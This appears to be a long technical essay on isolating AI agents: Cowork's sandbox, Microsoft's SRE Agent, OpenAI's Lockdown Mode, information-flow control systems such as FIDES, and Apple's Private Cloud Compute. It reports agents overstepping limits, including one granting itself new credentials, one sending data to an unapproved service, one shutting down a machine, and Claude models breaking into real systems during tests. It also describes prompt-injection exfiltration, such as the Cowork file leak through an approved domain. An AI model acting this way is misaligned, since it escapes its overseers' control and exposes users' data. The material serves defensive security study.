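That is true of the code, but Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* explains that in local sessions, Claude's own file tools and web fetches run directly on the computer, under permission rules in the application. These tools are now confined by newer software that Anthropic wrote itself, instead of by the hypervisor. Anthropic's own experience suggests that this kind of software deserves less trust.

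Anthropic extended Cowork from the desktop to the web and mobile phones on 7 July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic brings Cowork out of the desktop and onto web and mobile* (2026). Sessions then began to run on Anthropic's servers by default. Since 6 October, people on individual paid plans have had no setting to choose where a new task runs. Local sessions remain for existing desktop installations and for tasks that individual subscribers started before that date.

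In some ways the cloud version confines Claude more tightly. Each session gets a new sandbox, which the system destroys when the session ends. The sandbox cannot reach a company's private network, and the credentials inside it expire within hours. When Claude needs a file from the user's computer, the request goes through the desktop app, which must be online and opens only the folders the user has connected.

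The drawback is that more data leaves the computer, because Claude now processes local files on Anthropic's servers. The session and its files stay in the user's account even after the temporary sandbox is gone. A local session's history stays on the computer, where Anthropic's retention policies don't apply. According to *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026), a guide from Harmonic Security, which sells security for AI tools, Enterprise plan administrators can retrieve transcripts of local sessions through Anthropic but cannot delete the histories centrally.

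### Approving a destination approves everything it offers

In January 2026, the month Cowork launched, the security firm PromptArmor showed that Cowork could leak files through an approved domain. Willison described the finding on 14 January. Cowork allowed traffic only to listed domains, but the list had to include Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to work. Hidden instructions in a file led Claude to upload other files from the user's folder to an account on that service that the attacker controlled.

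As designed, the proxy had checked the destination, found it on the list and let the files through. But uploads to the user's account and to a stranger's account go to the same address. The list covered only the destination of a network request, which also includes an operation and, usually, the account the operation is for.

Anthropic now treats each domain on such a list as permission to use every function available there. Approving a domain also permits any functions its owner adds later. The mail server in Zhou and Zhang's example had the same gap, since a credential for sending mail to Alice could also be used to send mail to Bob.

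Anthropic repaired Cowork by adding a second proxy, which inspects traffic to Anthropic's own service and passes only requests carrying the token issued to that session. It put this proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers could not tell Cowork's requests from those of any other customer's program. This location is not ideal, because Anderson's reference monitor has to be protected from the programs it checks, and the proxy sits close to the code that Claude runs. Of the six main isolation mechanisms Anthropic lists for the machine, only two would still work if Claude gained full administrator rights inside it. In cloud sessions, by contrast, all outgoing traffic passes through a proxy outside the sandbox, where the code inside cannot reconfigure it.

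The same fix does not work for every domain. Claude Code's proxy does not normally inspect encrypted traffic, so it cannot check which function of a site a command is using. Anthropic warns that approving a broad domain such as github.com, where anyone can open an account and store files, can let data leak.

Anthropic also gives the more general advice to be wary of custom parts, since its hypervisors, gVisor and the standard filters on kernel requests all held while its own proxy failed. The advice is sensible, because attackers have spent years testing the standard parts. But it does not quite explain this failure, because a well-tested commercial firewall with the same list of domains would have let the same files through.

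Egress control also has to be switched on. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' prompts said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to it. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

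### What isolation costs

The most obvious drawback of sandboxing is that it makes Claude less useful. With network access off, Claude can still build a spreadsheet in claude.ai, but its code cannot install a missing library or fetch current prices. In Claude Code's sandbox, the container tool Docker does not work, most database programs cannot connect, and one common way of sending code to a server fails on a Mac.

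These failures annoy people and also weaken the boundary, because a sandbox that blocks too much ordinary work leads developers to add exceptions. For example, a developer whose database program will not connect can put it on a list of commands that run outside the sandbox with the developer's full access. If that program is a script in the project folder, Claude can edit the script and then run it without the sandbox's limits.

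Stronger isolation also takes more time and computing power. Claude Code's sandbox adds little delay, but a virtual machine has to start a second operating system before it can run anything.

Another objection companies raised to Cowork was that their security teams could not monitor what Claude did in it. Many companies install endpoint detection software on staff computers, which monitors running programs for signs of an attack. The software can detect that the virtual machine confining Claude is running, but not what happens inside it. Moving Cowork to the cloud has not solved this, because the work no longer happens on the company's computers.

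For several months, customers had little to use in place of endpoint software. Syracuse University's *Claude Cowork*, a review by the university's IT staff, called the lack of central records the most critical concern. At that time, Cowork's activity did not appear in Anthropic's audit logs or in its Compliance API, which customers use to retrieve records of what their staff do with Claude. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* has since announced that customers can retrieve Cowork sessions too, and Harmonic Security dates general availability to 26 August 2026. This largely resolves the complaint about records, but it does not replace endpoint software, which can stop a suspicious program while it is running.

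### How Microsoft and OpenAI draw the line

Microsoft reached similar conclusions with Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud services. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026), by Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal of Microsoft, describes four failures that involved no attacker:

- The agent's access to a code repository expired, and it arranged new credentials for itself.
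- It sent a test image to an unapproved outside service because it had no tool for reading text in pictures.
- It found a customer's password or key and saved it to memory, with a note never to use it.
- It shut down a virtual machine after a safety check became unavailable, because the case resembled an earlier one in which shutting down had been safe.

In the original design, the harness, its credentials and the code the agent wrote shared one machine. Microsoft moved the agent's code and tools into a separate small virtual machine and kept the harness outside, where the agent cannot read or change it. The boundary blocks outgoing traffic unless a rule allows it.

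Microsoft also found that a list of approved domains was not enough, since a thief could use a stolen credential at the services the agent needs. It therefore keeps real credentials out of the sandbox. A program inside receives a placeholder, which a proxy at the boundary replaces with the real credential for one request, one destination and one operation. This is narrower than Cowork's token, which covers a whole session. Claude Code offers an optional version of this placeholder system.

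None of this would have prevented the mistaken shutdown, because the agent had permission to do what it did. To prevent such mistakes, Microsoft still requires a human to approve every change to a production system and blocks deletions outright. It is building a separate check that will let low-risk changes through. Mehta and Agarwal also report that, until a recent fix, an action blocked through one tool was possible through another. In June 2026, Microsoft's documentation still listed "Unrestricted" as the default network mode, though it recommended a more controlled mode for production use.

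OpenAI took a blunter approach, disabling features that could let private data out. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) presents an optional setting for organisations with sensitive data, which OpenAI extended to personal accounts in June. The setting turns off ChatGPT's agent mode and deep research tool, and stops ChatGPT from downloading files. ChatGPT can still browse the web, but only by reading copies of pages that OpenAI has already stored. This prevents it from sending private data to a website's operator through a live request.

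According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, injected instructions can still reach the model and spoil its answer. The setting blocks the last step of an attack, in which data leave. Willison thought this looked "really good", and it is a sound target because blocking a connection is much easier than recognising every malicious sentence. The setting makes the assistant less useful, and OpenAI says most people do not need it.

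Lockdown Mode also covers less than its name suggests. It does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and people with personal accounts can switch it off for a single chat. It does not change what ChatGPT keeps in memory or whether OpenAI may use conversations to improve its models. In workplaces with managed accounts, administrators decide which connected apps stay available. If they let a mail app send messages, Lockdown Mode does not check those messages for sensitive data such as payroll records.

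## Tracking where data may flow: Microsoft's FIDES agent

Access control limits who may open the payroll file, but it does not cover salaries copied into a summary, an email or an agent's memory. Egress control, such as Cowork's list of approved domains, checks where data is going but not where it came from. With information-flow control, the harness checks both by comparing the label on the data with the destination before anything leaves.

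Christodorescu and colleagues reviewed eleven real attacks on agents, including the leak through *ping* and Amp's edited settings file. In all eleven, information flowed where it should not have: secrets leaked out, or a stranger's text influenced the agent's decisions. Only six involved excessive permissions.

### Labels and how they combine

In 1976 the computer scientist Dorothy Denning proposed ordering labels in a lattice. The notation a ⊑ b means label b is at least as restrictive as label a, so data labelled a may flow to a place labelled b. The join, a ⊔ b, is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. Anything computed from two inputs receives the join of their labels.

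The simplest lattice has two labels, L for public and H for secret, with L ⊑ H. Since L ⊔ H = H, a report that mixes public figures with a single secret one is secret.

A more useful label is the set of people who may read the data. Fewer readers means a tighter restriction, so the join is the intersection of the sets. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, then a summary of both has the label

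{Ana, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, Dev} = {Ben, Carla}

Each source had three readers and the summary has two. If the summary also draws on a third document, which only Carla and Eva may read, Carla is the only reader left. Content with reader set S may go to an audience R only if R ⊆ S, meaning that everyone in the audience has permission to read it. In the earlier case, an agent combined a document for partners with a confidential quarterly report. The rule blocks sending the result to the partner, who is not in the report's reader set and therefore not in the intersection.

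A second kind of label records whether data is trustworthy. The order is T (trusted) ⊑ U (untrusted), and anything that mixes the two is untrusted. The label can also be the set of people who could have written the data. The join is then the union, because every contributor to either source may have influenced the result. A system can use both kinds of label at once, for example to mark a private email from a stranger as secret and untrusted.

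### One request, with a malicious email in the inbox

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, an agent that Microsoft researchers built around these labels. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to summarize recent emails about Project X and send the summary to the user's manager. One email in the inbox contains an attacker's instruction to send the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. The attacker can write emails and web pages but cannot change the user's request, the agent's own instructions or the descriptions of its tools.

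The simplest approach keeps one label for the whole conversation, equal to the join of the labels on everything the model has read. The user's request is trusted and public, but the conversation becomes untrusted once the emails arrive. Before each tool call, ordinary code checks that any action with consequences comes from a trusted conversation, so it refuses to send the top message to the attacker. It also refuses to send the summary to the manager, because the model made that request after reading the same emails.

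FIDES gets round this by keeping the emails away from the model that plans the work:

1. The planning model reads the request and calls the mail tool.
2. The tool returns the emails with a label on each field. The harness puts any field that would tighten the conversation's label into a variable, a named slot in its own memory. The planning model sees only a name such as *read_emails_0*. Fields with trusted labels stay visible.
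3. The planning model cannot summarise text it has not seen, so it passes the variable's name to a second language model, which has no tools. The second model reads the emails and writes the summary. The harness stores this in a new variable and gives it the join of the labels of everything that went into it.
4. The planning model asks to send the new variable to the manager. It still has not read an email, so its decision to send and its choice of recipient are both trusted.
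5. Ordinary code checks the call against the policy. If the call passes, the harness replaces the variable's name with the summary and sends it.

The malicious instruction reaches the second model and may spoil the summary or leave it empty, but that model cannot send anything, and the planning model never receives the instruction. Willison proposed this arrangement in 2023 as the "Dual LLM" pattern. FIDES refines it by hiding only the data that would change the conversation's label, so the planning model can still use the rest.

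The policy also determines whether the manager may read the summary. If one of the emails went only to the user and a colleague, the manager is not in that email's reader set and so not in the summary's. A strict policy would block the message. For sending email, Costa and colleagues used a more permissive policy, which allows disclosure outside the reader set if the decision to send is trusted, because the user asked for it and presumably meant it. This form of declassification relies on the user's judgement, and a user who has forgotten that the thread contains pay figures gets no warning.

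### Answers of a fixed form

In some tasks the planning model needs information from the data to choose its next step. For example, a user might ask the agent to check the latest emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add the meeting to the calendar. The second model can answer yes or no to whether there is a request. The software that generates the second model's output prevents any other text, so an injected instruction cannot reach the planning model through the answer.

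A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and a choice among *k* options carries at most log₂ *k* bits. If the second model can choose only between scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply and forwarding the email, its answer gives the planning model at most about 1.6 bits. FIDES adds the form of the answer to the label, ranking yes-or-no answers lowest, then choices from a fixed list, then free text. A policy can then accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject untrusted free text.

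One bit is too small to hold an instruction, but it can still do harm if a lot depends on it. A stranger who emails a false meeting request gets a false meeting into the calendar. The stranger can't choose what action the agent takes, but still supplies the date and participants, because the second model extracts them from the email into a variable for the calendar tool.

### The 2025 tests

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, whose tasks take place in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. They paired each of the 97 user tasks with whichever of the 36 attacks were available in the same environment, and assumed the attacker knew the agent's tools. They ran it with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, which are now old.

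With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either agent. The security therefore came from the checks, while the variables let FIDES finish more tasks with the checks running.

These counts reflect a manual review. AgentDojo had scored some attacks as successful when the policy had blocked the action, and others when the policy allowed the action. FIDES does not try to stop attacks that only alter the agent's wording, for example by making it praise a particular place to visit, and the reviewers excluded these too.

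The labels also favoured the defence. AgentDojo has no labels of its own, so the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. This meant that no attack could come through a field wrongly marked as trusted. The zero result is good evidence that the checks work when the labels are right, but a company would have to label its data without knowing in advance which fields attackers will use.

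The cost appears in the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking. These are the percentages for o1, the stronger model:

| | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 | 84 |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 | 44 |
| FIDES with checks | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 | 61 |

Usefulness fell from 84% to 61%, which is more than most offices would accept, though Costa and colleagues call the loss modest. With GPT-4o, it fell from 84% to 50%. Part of the difference between the models came from avoidable mistakes, such as GPT-4o confusing variable names, and current models would probably make fewer of them.

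Better models cannot recover all of this loss. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. The harness cannot distinguish this from prompt injection, so it blocks the payment. In about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks, the right next step depends on the content of the data, compared with 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks. Fixed-form answers are meant for such cases, but the researchers did not enable them in this evaluation, so it does not measure how many more tasks the agent could complete with them.

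One success was accidental. A user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The transaction descriptions were untrusted and stored in variables, which the model never read. It judged a payment suspicious because it was large, and changed the password. No rule blocked the change, because the decision was based only on trusted data.

### What the guarantee covers

Costa and colleagues prove that the labelled loop can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Take two versions of the stored data, d₁ and d₂, that differ only in their secrets. Let g stand for the effect of the sequence of tool calls the agent makes. Explicit secrecy requires that

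if d₁ =_L d₂, then g(d₁) =_L g(d₂)

where =_L means "has the same public part". If the same calls run on both versions, the public results have to be identical, so no secret has ended up in a public place. This includes secrets that a model has reworded, since the harness labels a model's output by what the model read and ignores the wording.

The condition is limited because it holds g fixed, while secret data can also influence which calls the agent makes. For example, if a confidential report leads an agent to open an insolvency lawyer's website, whoever runs the site can see the visit, even if the request contains none of the report's text. A single choice between two options reveals at most one bit, but twenty such choices can distinguish about a million possibilities.

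A stronger property, non-interference, would exclude these implicit flows as well. Costa and colleagues reject it as too restrictive, because an agent that had read anything secret would lose nearly every tool with publicly visible effects. TaintDroid, an earlier system for tracking private data on phones, did not track implicit flows either. The proof also does not cover what an observer could learn from the timing of calls or the size of network packets.

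FIDES also depends on accurate labels. It can infer an email's readers from its address lines, but the message may have been shared more widely since. Reader sets, like file permissions, also don't enforce purpose limitation.

### Label creep

A join can make a label stricter but never looser, which causes label creep. An agent that works for long enough will eventually touch something secret, and from then on everything it produces is labeled secret, even replies that have nothing to do with the secret data. FIDES slows label creep by holding restricted data in variables, outside the planning model's input, but that data keeps its labels and still passes them on.

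The problem grows when several agents share the work. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) asked how much of this problem a better arrangement of agents could prevent. They used a simulator with no language model. Each task was a random network of tool calls, some of which depended on the results of others. Most experiments used 20 calls per task. An agent that called a sensitive tool received a high label and kept it. Messages between agents with no direct link passed through other agents, which picked up the label too.

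The researchers measured lost usefulness as the share of tool calls that introduced a high label or ran under one. They compared nine fixed ways of connecting five agents, including a ring, a star with a central coordinator, and a mesh in which every agent could reach every other. Denser networks, which have more of the possible direct links between agents, tended to lose less usefulness (rank correlation −0.96). Networks with longer average paths tended to lose more (correlation up to 0.87).

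This strong correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because it rests on nine networks and follows largely from the simulator's rules, under which every intermediary picks up the label and direct links remove intermediaries. Letting agents pass data directly to the agent that needs it is still reasonable. Grouping the sensitive tools in a few agents also reduced the loss, as did spreading the work over more agents. However, every link is another channel to monitor, and the number of links in a full mesh grows from 10 with five agents to 190 with twenty.

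Every arrangement had some loss, even an ideal network with exactly the direct links the task needed. This is unavoidable because the measure counts a sensitive call as a loss wherever it runs. If 10 of 20 calls are sensitive, the loss is at least 50% under any design. These percentages are also not rates of failed tasks, since a real policy might not block a call with a high label. But Gregory and colleagues are right to conclude that better design can slow the spread of labels and that only declassification can remove one.

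### Labels that last from Monday to Tuesday

An agent with memory can also lose labels between sessions. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, describe a user who asks an agent on Monday to find an invoice from a company called Acme and remember the details. The invoice contains an attacker's account number. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay it. If the agent has lost the label by then, the account number looks like the agent's own knowledge.

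SPA stores each result together with its label. When a later request arrives, the planning model receives only a description of what is in memory, such as "details of the Acme invoice". It then writes a complete plan before any tool runs, in a small language with six kinds of step. Ordinary code checks the whole plan against the labels and either runs it exactly as written or rejects it. The planning model cannot try again after a rejection, because an attacker might exploit a series of revisions.

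Having the full plan in advance also allows SPA to deal with some of the implicit flows that FIDES leaves open. If a step runs only when condition *p* holds, the step inherits the label of *p*:

pc′ = pc ⊔ λ(*p*)

Here pc is the label of the circumstances in which the plan is running, and λ(*p*) is the label of the data in the condition. If the policy for the web tool did not permit secret input, a plan that opened the lawyer's website only when the secret report showed a loss would fail the check.

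SPA is also stricter about the details of an action, because it requires every input to be trustworthy enough for the tool. The payment rule that Costa and colleagues tested checks only whether the decision to pay is trusted, not the label on the account number. If the number were stored in a variable, that rule would let Tuesday's payment go to the attacker. FIDES can also enforce a rule on the recipient, but the tested rule did not include one. SPA would block the attacker's payment, but it would also block payment of an honest invoice, because a genuine account number also arrives in a document from outside. Girrens and Wang suggest that future systems could raise the number's label after an explicit check.

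In their tests on AgentDojo with GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, turning on these strict label checks cut the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 53.0% to 29.0%. It also cut the attack success rate from 0.4% to 0.0% of 949 attempts. The labels stopped four attacks, all on the same banking task. Writing the plan before reading any untrusted data had already stopped nearly all the others.

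In a version of the benchmark that spreads each task over several requests, completion fell from 62.5% to 35.3%, and 0.2% of attacks succeeded with the checks on. AgentDojo counted two of those attacks as successes even though SPA had rejected the plan. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that this was a weak test of the Monday-to-Tuesday problem because nobody had designed the attacks to stay in memory. When they let the planning model read the stored values directly, still only 0.6% of attacks succeeded.

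### Estimating what influenced the model

FIDES and SPA both assume that everything a model reads affects everything it writes. This assumption is safe but often false, since a model may read ten emails and take its answer from one. According to Costa and colleagues, Siddiqui and colleagues look for a smaller set of inputs that yields an equally good answer, regenerate the answer from those inputs alone, and join only those inputs' labels.

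In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) try to trace influence in more detail. Their program, NeuroTaint, examines an agent's logs after the work is done, so it can report a leak but not block one. For each sensitive action, it first searches for signs of the source text, from exact copies of a hidden marker to passages with a similar meaning. If it finds none, it replaces the suspect source in a version of the history with neutral text and has a language model judge whether the agent would still have taken the action. It also saves its record of sources between sessions.

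The second test can detect influence that isn't visible in the text. In one example, a poisoned search result contains an instruction for an agent to submit its findings to an outside address before continuing, and the agent does so. The research it sends may contain none of the attacker's wording, but the agent would not have sent it without the search result.

Cai and colleagues built their own benchmark of 400 scenarios, half of them with a real flow from source to action. NeuroTaint missed 13 flows and raised 16 false alarms, while a baseline modelled on FIDES missed 92 and raised 106. The F1 score, which combines both kinds of error, was 0.928 for NeuroTaint and 0.522 for the baseline.

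The comparison makes FIDES look weak. The false alarms are expected, because FIDES restricts any action that *could* carry restricted data, whereas the benchmark measures whether the action actually carried it. The misses are more surprising, because FIDES labels a model's output with everything the model has read and so should miss very little within one session. The baseline raised no alarms on four of the benchmark's twenty agent toolkits, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses and suggests a poor fit between the baseline and those toolkits. On InjecAgent and ToolEmu, two older benchmarks that test only whether behaviour was unsafe, the two methods scored almost the same.

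NeuroTaint looks useful for investigating an incident, and it adds only about a quarter of a second per run. Using it to decide when to remove labels would be risky. A system that cleared data whenever NeuroTaint found no influence would have wrongly cleared 13 of the 200 real flows, and an attacker could search for other flows that it misses.

### Declassification with a checker

In most organisations, people relax labels by judgement. Someone reads the summary, decides that it reveals nothing confidential and sends it. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSeal, a system in which a language model makes this judgement and ordinary code decides when to ask for it. FlowSeal protects a person's private records from outsiders who try to persuade the person's AI assistant to reveal them.

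FlowSeal intercepts every attempt to write or share. Messages to recipients the owner trusts go through, and messages to blocked recipients do not. For everyone else, content *c* may go to destination *d* only if

ℓ(*c*) ⊑ ℓ(*d*) or declassify(*c*, *d*) = SAFE

where ℓ gives the label. The declassify step is a separate language model that sees the protected records and the proposed message, but none of the conversation in which an outsider may have been applying pressure. It has to answer with one word, SAFE or BLOCKED. The owner can also approve a disclosure directly.

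Shim and colleagues prove that no protected record reaches an unauthorised outsider unless FlowSeal's checker wrongly answers SAFE. This is a large exception, because the code guarantees that the check takes place, but the answer is a model's judgement and therefore probabilistic. Christodorescu and colleagues suspect that provable defences built on such a component may be impossible. Shim and colleagues also wrongly write that FIDES leaves all its enforcement to the language model. Ordinary code makes the decision in FIDES too. A more useful contrast is that FIDES can limit how many bits an answer releases, while FlowSeal can release a whole paragraph if its checker classifies it as harmless.

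The experiments indicate how much declassification helps. In one attack, an outsider asked the assistant to fill in its part of a shared document. With the checker working, 0.5% of the sensitive items leaked, and the assistant completed 72.4% of a separate set of harmless tasks. When the researchers replaced the checker with a fixed answer of BLOCKED, 1.3% of the items leaked and the assistant completed none of the harmless tasks, because every recipient was unknown and the simulated owners ignored requests for approval. With a fixed answer of SAFE, the assistant completed 79.4% of the harmless tasks, but 24.9% of the items leaked.

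Across the attacks tested, between 0% and 3.3% of items leaked. The checker's main weakness was paraphrase. Shim and colleagues warn that an attacker might also split a fact across several messages that each look harmless. They excluded prompt injection, the attack FIDES was built to stop, so these figures do not show how well FlowSeal would resist it.

FlowSeal also tends to hold back data that its owner is willing to share. In another test, the outsider had a legitimate reason to ask and the owner would have agreed. FlowSeal's assistant delivered the records 32.7% of the time, compared with 61% to 86% for four prompt-based defences, largely because it asked the owner for permission less often.

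## Servers built to keep nothing: Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Labels can restrict where an agent sends data, but the company that runs the model has usually already received it. Prompts reach its servers in readable form, and an engineer could log one, copy it into a backup or read it while fixing a fault. Most AI companies limit this through internal policies or zero-retention contracts, which work only if people follow them. With Private Cloud Compute, Apple has tried to build servers that cannot keep the data.

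Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles requests that are too demanding for the AI models on an iPhone, iPad or Mac. It launched in 2024 on servers with Apple's own chips, and in June 2026 Apple began extending it to machines in Google's data centres. Apple could not protect these requests the way it protects iMessage, where only the sender and the recipient can decrypt a message, because the server must decrypt a prompt for the model to answer it. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, published in June 2024, describes a design in which the device encrypts each request directly to the server that will process it. The rest of the design restricts what that server can do with the decrypted text.

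### One request, from phone to server and back

Suppose a user asks for a summary of an e-mail thread that is too long for the phone's own model.

1. The phone builds a request from the text, the name of the model it needs and a few settings. A load balancer, which spreads work across the data centre, offers the phone a small group of servers, or nodes, that are likely to be free.
2. The phone checks each node's attestation, a signed statement of which software the node is running. It rejects any node whose software is missing from a public log, or whose key lacks a certificate from Apple.
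3. The phone encrypts the request so that only the nodes that passed can decrypt it.
4. The request travels through a relay run by another company, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple. The load balancer forwards the request but has no key to read it.
5. A node decrypts the request, runs the model and returns the summary.
6. The node deletes the user's data.

The attestation identifies software by its measurement, a short number that a cryptographic hash function computes from the code. Changing even one character of the code changes the number. A node with altered software therefore cannot present the published measurement unless someone has also compromised the measuring hardware.

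Deletion relies on three mechanisms. The program that runs the model deletes each request's data when it finishes. In case some data stays in memory by mistake, the node periodically discards the memory areas that handle user data and starts fresh ones. Finally, the node encrypts its disk with random keys. The Secure Enclave, a separate security processor in Apple's chips, replaces those keys at every restart and never saves the old ones, so nobody can read data written to the disk before the restart.

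Recycling the memory and changing the disk keys both limit the damage if Apple's deletion code has a bug. However, the node recycles memory only from time to time, and it changes the disk keys only when it restarts, which may be long after the request. Until then, deletion depends on ordinary software working as intended.

### Five requirements and their mechanisms

| Requirement | What it demands | Main mechanisms |
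|---|---|---|
| Stateless computation | The node uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none of it afterwards | Deletion after each request, recycled memory, disk keys that change at each restart |
| Enforceable guarantees | Technology enforces the promises, without relying on components outside the nodes | Only code that Apple has signed and approved for that node can run; load balancers hold no keys |
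| No privileged runtime access | Apple's staff cannot bypass the protections, even during an outage | No remote command line, no debugging tools, no general-purpose log |
| Non-targetability | An attacker cannot single out one person's requests without attacking the whole system | Relay, anonymous credentials, small groups of nodes, hardware inspection |
| Verifiable transparency | Outsiders can check the software and confirm that the same software is in use | Public log, published software, research tools |

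Under the third requirement, PCC nodes have no login that gives engineers wide powers. Data centres normally depend on such logins to repair failed services, but an engineer using one may copy personal data in the process. Before handling user data, each PCC node also enters a Restricted Execution Mode, in which only programs on a fixed list can run. Engineers receive only measurements and log entries whose form Apple has specified and reviewed in advance.

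Non-targetability is meant to stop an attacker who has broken into one node, perhaps by tampering with the hardware, from steering a particular user's requests, such as a politician's, to that node. Apple therefore tries to ensure that nothing outside the encrypted request identifies the sender.

This creates a difficulty, because Apple still has to reject requests from people who are not entitled to use the service. It uses single-use credentials based on RSA blind signatures. In the textbook version, Apple publishes two numbers, *N* and *e*, and keeps a third, *d*, secret. The phone chooses a random token *m* and a random number *r*, and sends Apple the disguised token

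*m*·*r*ᵉ mod *N*

Apple confirms that the phone is entitled to a credential and signs what it received, which gives

(*m*·*r*ᵉ)ᵈ = *m*ᵈ·*r* mod *N*

The phone divides by *r* to get *m*ᵈ, a valid signature on a token Apple has never seen. When the token later arrives with a request, Apple can verify the signature but cannot tell which phone obtained it.

The small groups of nodes limit the damage further. If each request went to 10 nodes out of 1,000, for example, one compromised node could decrypt about 1% of requests, and the attacker could not choose which. An attacker who also controlled the load balancer could try to favour the compromised node, but Apple says auditors could detect the skewed selection statistically.

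### What the public log proves

Apple records the measurement of every production release in an append-only log, from which nobody can remove an entry undetected. Phones send data only to servers running logged software. To run a version that recorded prompts, Apple would have to list it in the log and later publish the program itself.

Apple promises to publish each release within 90 days of logging it, or when the related software update becomes available, if that is sooner. Logging a release commits Apple to it immediately, but phones may trust that release for weeks before outsiders can examine it. A version that records user data could in principle run during those weeks, though Apple could not later deny having approved it.

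Researchers can run a copy of the node software on a Mac in a Virtual Research Environment. SecurityWeek reported that Apple had also released source code for several important parts, including those that validate attestations and filter logs, and offered $50,000 to $1 million for serious flaws. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), from the security company Sentry, reports that a Sentry researcher used this environment to find a flaw in the nodes' start-up software that undermined PCC's privacy guarantees, and that Apple paid $150,000 for the discovery.

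This is good evidence that outsiders can do useful checks. It also shows the limits of attestation, because the flaw was in the software Apple had published. A phone can verify that a node is running the approved program by comparing measurements, but someone still has to check whether that program is safe.

As a simpler check, users can export a report of the requests their device has sent to PCC. The service does keep some data. Apple discloses that it may collect the approximate size of a request and its answer, the feature involved and the time taken, but says that none of this includes the content or identifies the user.

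Apple publishes source code for only part of the system, so outsiders must examine the rest as compiled programs, which are much harder to analyse. Outsiders also cannot use the software log to confirm that a chip is genuine or that a server was not altered on its way to the data centre. The log does not restrict how Apple might use the service in future. *PCC* (2024), a review by the security firm Trail of Bits, pointed out that Apple can keep its promise to retain nothing if a model only answers requests, but not if the same data is used to train a model, because the model's weights would preserve some of it. Apple's design describes only answering requests.

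### What the auditors examined

The hardware gap matters because a phone trusts any node whose key Apple has certified. If Apple certified a tampered machine by mistake, that machine might sign a false attestation, and the public log would not show it.

Apple photographs each server's components in high resolution at the factory, seals the server with a tamper switch and inspects it again on arrival. It issues certificates in a ceremony that requires people from three separate Apple teams. An automated toolkit, which may process thousands of nodes at once, runs five checks on each node before an offline system signs its certificate.

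The accounting firm EY examined this process for a SOC 3 report, a standard type of audit of a service company's controls. On 25 June 2026, EY gave its opinion that the controls were effective from 1 May 2025 to 30 April 2026. The audit is useful because EY could inspect procedures that outside researchers cannot see.

The audit covers only the system for preparing and certifying nodes, not PCC as a whole. EY gave no opinion on the performance or integrity of Apple's AI services, or on Apple's wider cybersecurity programme. It did not test physical security at Digital Realty, Equinix or NEXTDC, the three companies that house some of the servers. The audit period ended more than five weeks before Apple announced the move to Google Cloud, and the report describes only Apple's own hardware.

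### Moving onto Google's machines

Apple built its latest models with Google, using technology from Google's Gemini models. According to iDrop News' *Siri Isn’t Gemini*, only AFM 3 Cloud Pro runs on Google's machines, and the other cloud models still run on Apple chips. AFM 3 Cloud Pro does the work that needs the most computing power, including complex reasoning and tool use by agents.

Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, published on 8 June 2026, keeps all five requirements. Apple still controls the PCC software, phones still reject software that Apple has not approved, and Apple promises to publish every program for inspection. The underlying hardware is new, with Intel processors, NVIDIA graphics chips and Google's Titan security chip.

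This hardware relies on confidential computing, which keeps a virtual machine's memory encrypted and isolated while it is in use. Normally, whoever controls the hypervisor can read that memory. Intel's version, TDX, is meant to prevent this, and NVIDIA has a matching feature for its graphics chips. A customer can then process private data on a rented computer without trusting the cloud provider's staff.

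Users have to trust the chip makers. Apple itself designed the chip, the operating system and the certificates for its own servers. On Google Cloud, users also depend on Intel and NVIDIA to have built their protections correctly, and on Google to run its data centres and security chip honestly. Google Cloud announced a vulnerability in Intel's TDX firmware in February 2026, four months before Apple's announcement. Attackers with physical access to a machine can also defeat some confidential-computing hardware.

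In addition to relying on this hardware, Apple treats all the software on the machine, including the host system that Google would normally control, as a possible source of data leaks. It applies its rules on public inspection and staff access to all of that software. A separate confidential virtual machine, isolated from outside input, holds the keys. Apple also added two safeguards for rented hardware.

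The first is an append-only ledger of every piece of Google hardware in PCC. A genuine attestation can still come from a machine in the wrong building, where an attacker has unlimited time to tamper with it. Flashbots, which develops tools for checking attestations, describes a similar safeguard for Google's other customers, a public registry that shows whether a given Intel machine belongs to Google. According to InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026), Apple's ledger tracks the physical components independently, so Apple does not have to rely on Google to know what is in the fleet.

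As a second safeguard, Apple requires at least two roots of trust from independent vendors for any component that could leak user data. A root of trust is the hardware key from which a chain of attestation starts. If everything depended on Intel's key, an attacker who stole it could make a fake machine look genuine. Requiring two roots makes forgery much harder, but it doesn't protect against a flaw in software that both roots correctly identify. Google supplies one of the security chips and also runs the building, so a check on Google needs a second root from another vendor.

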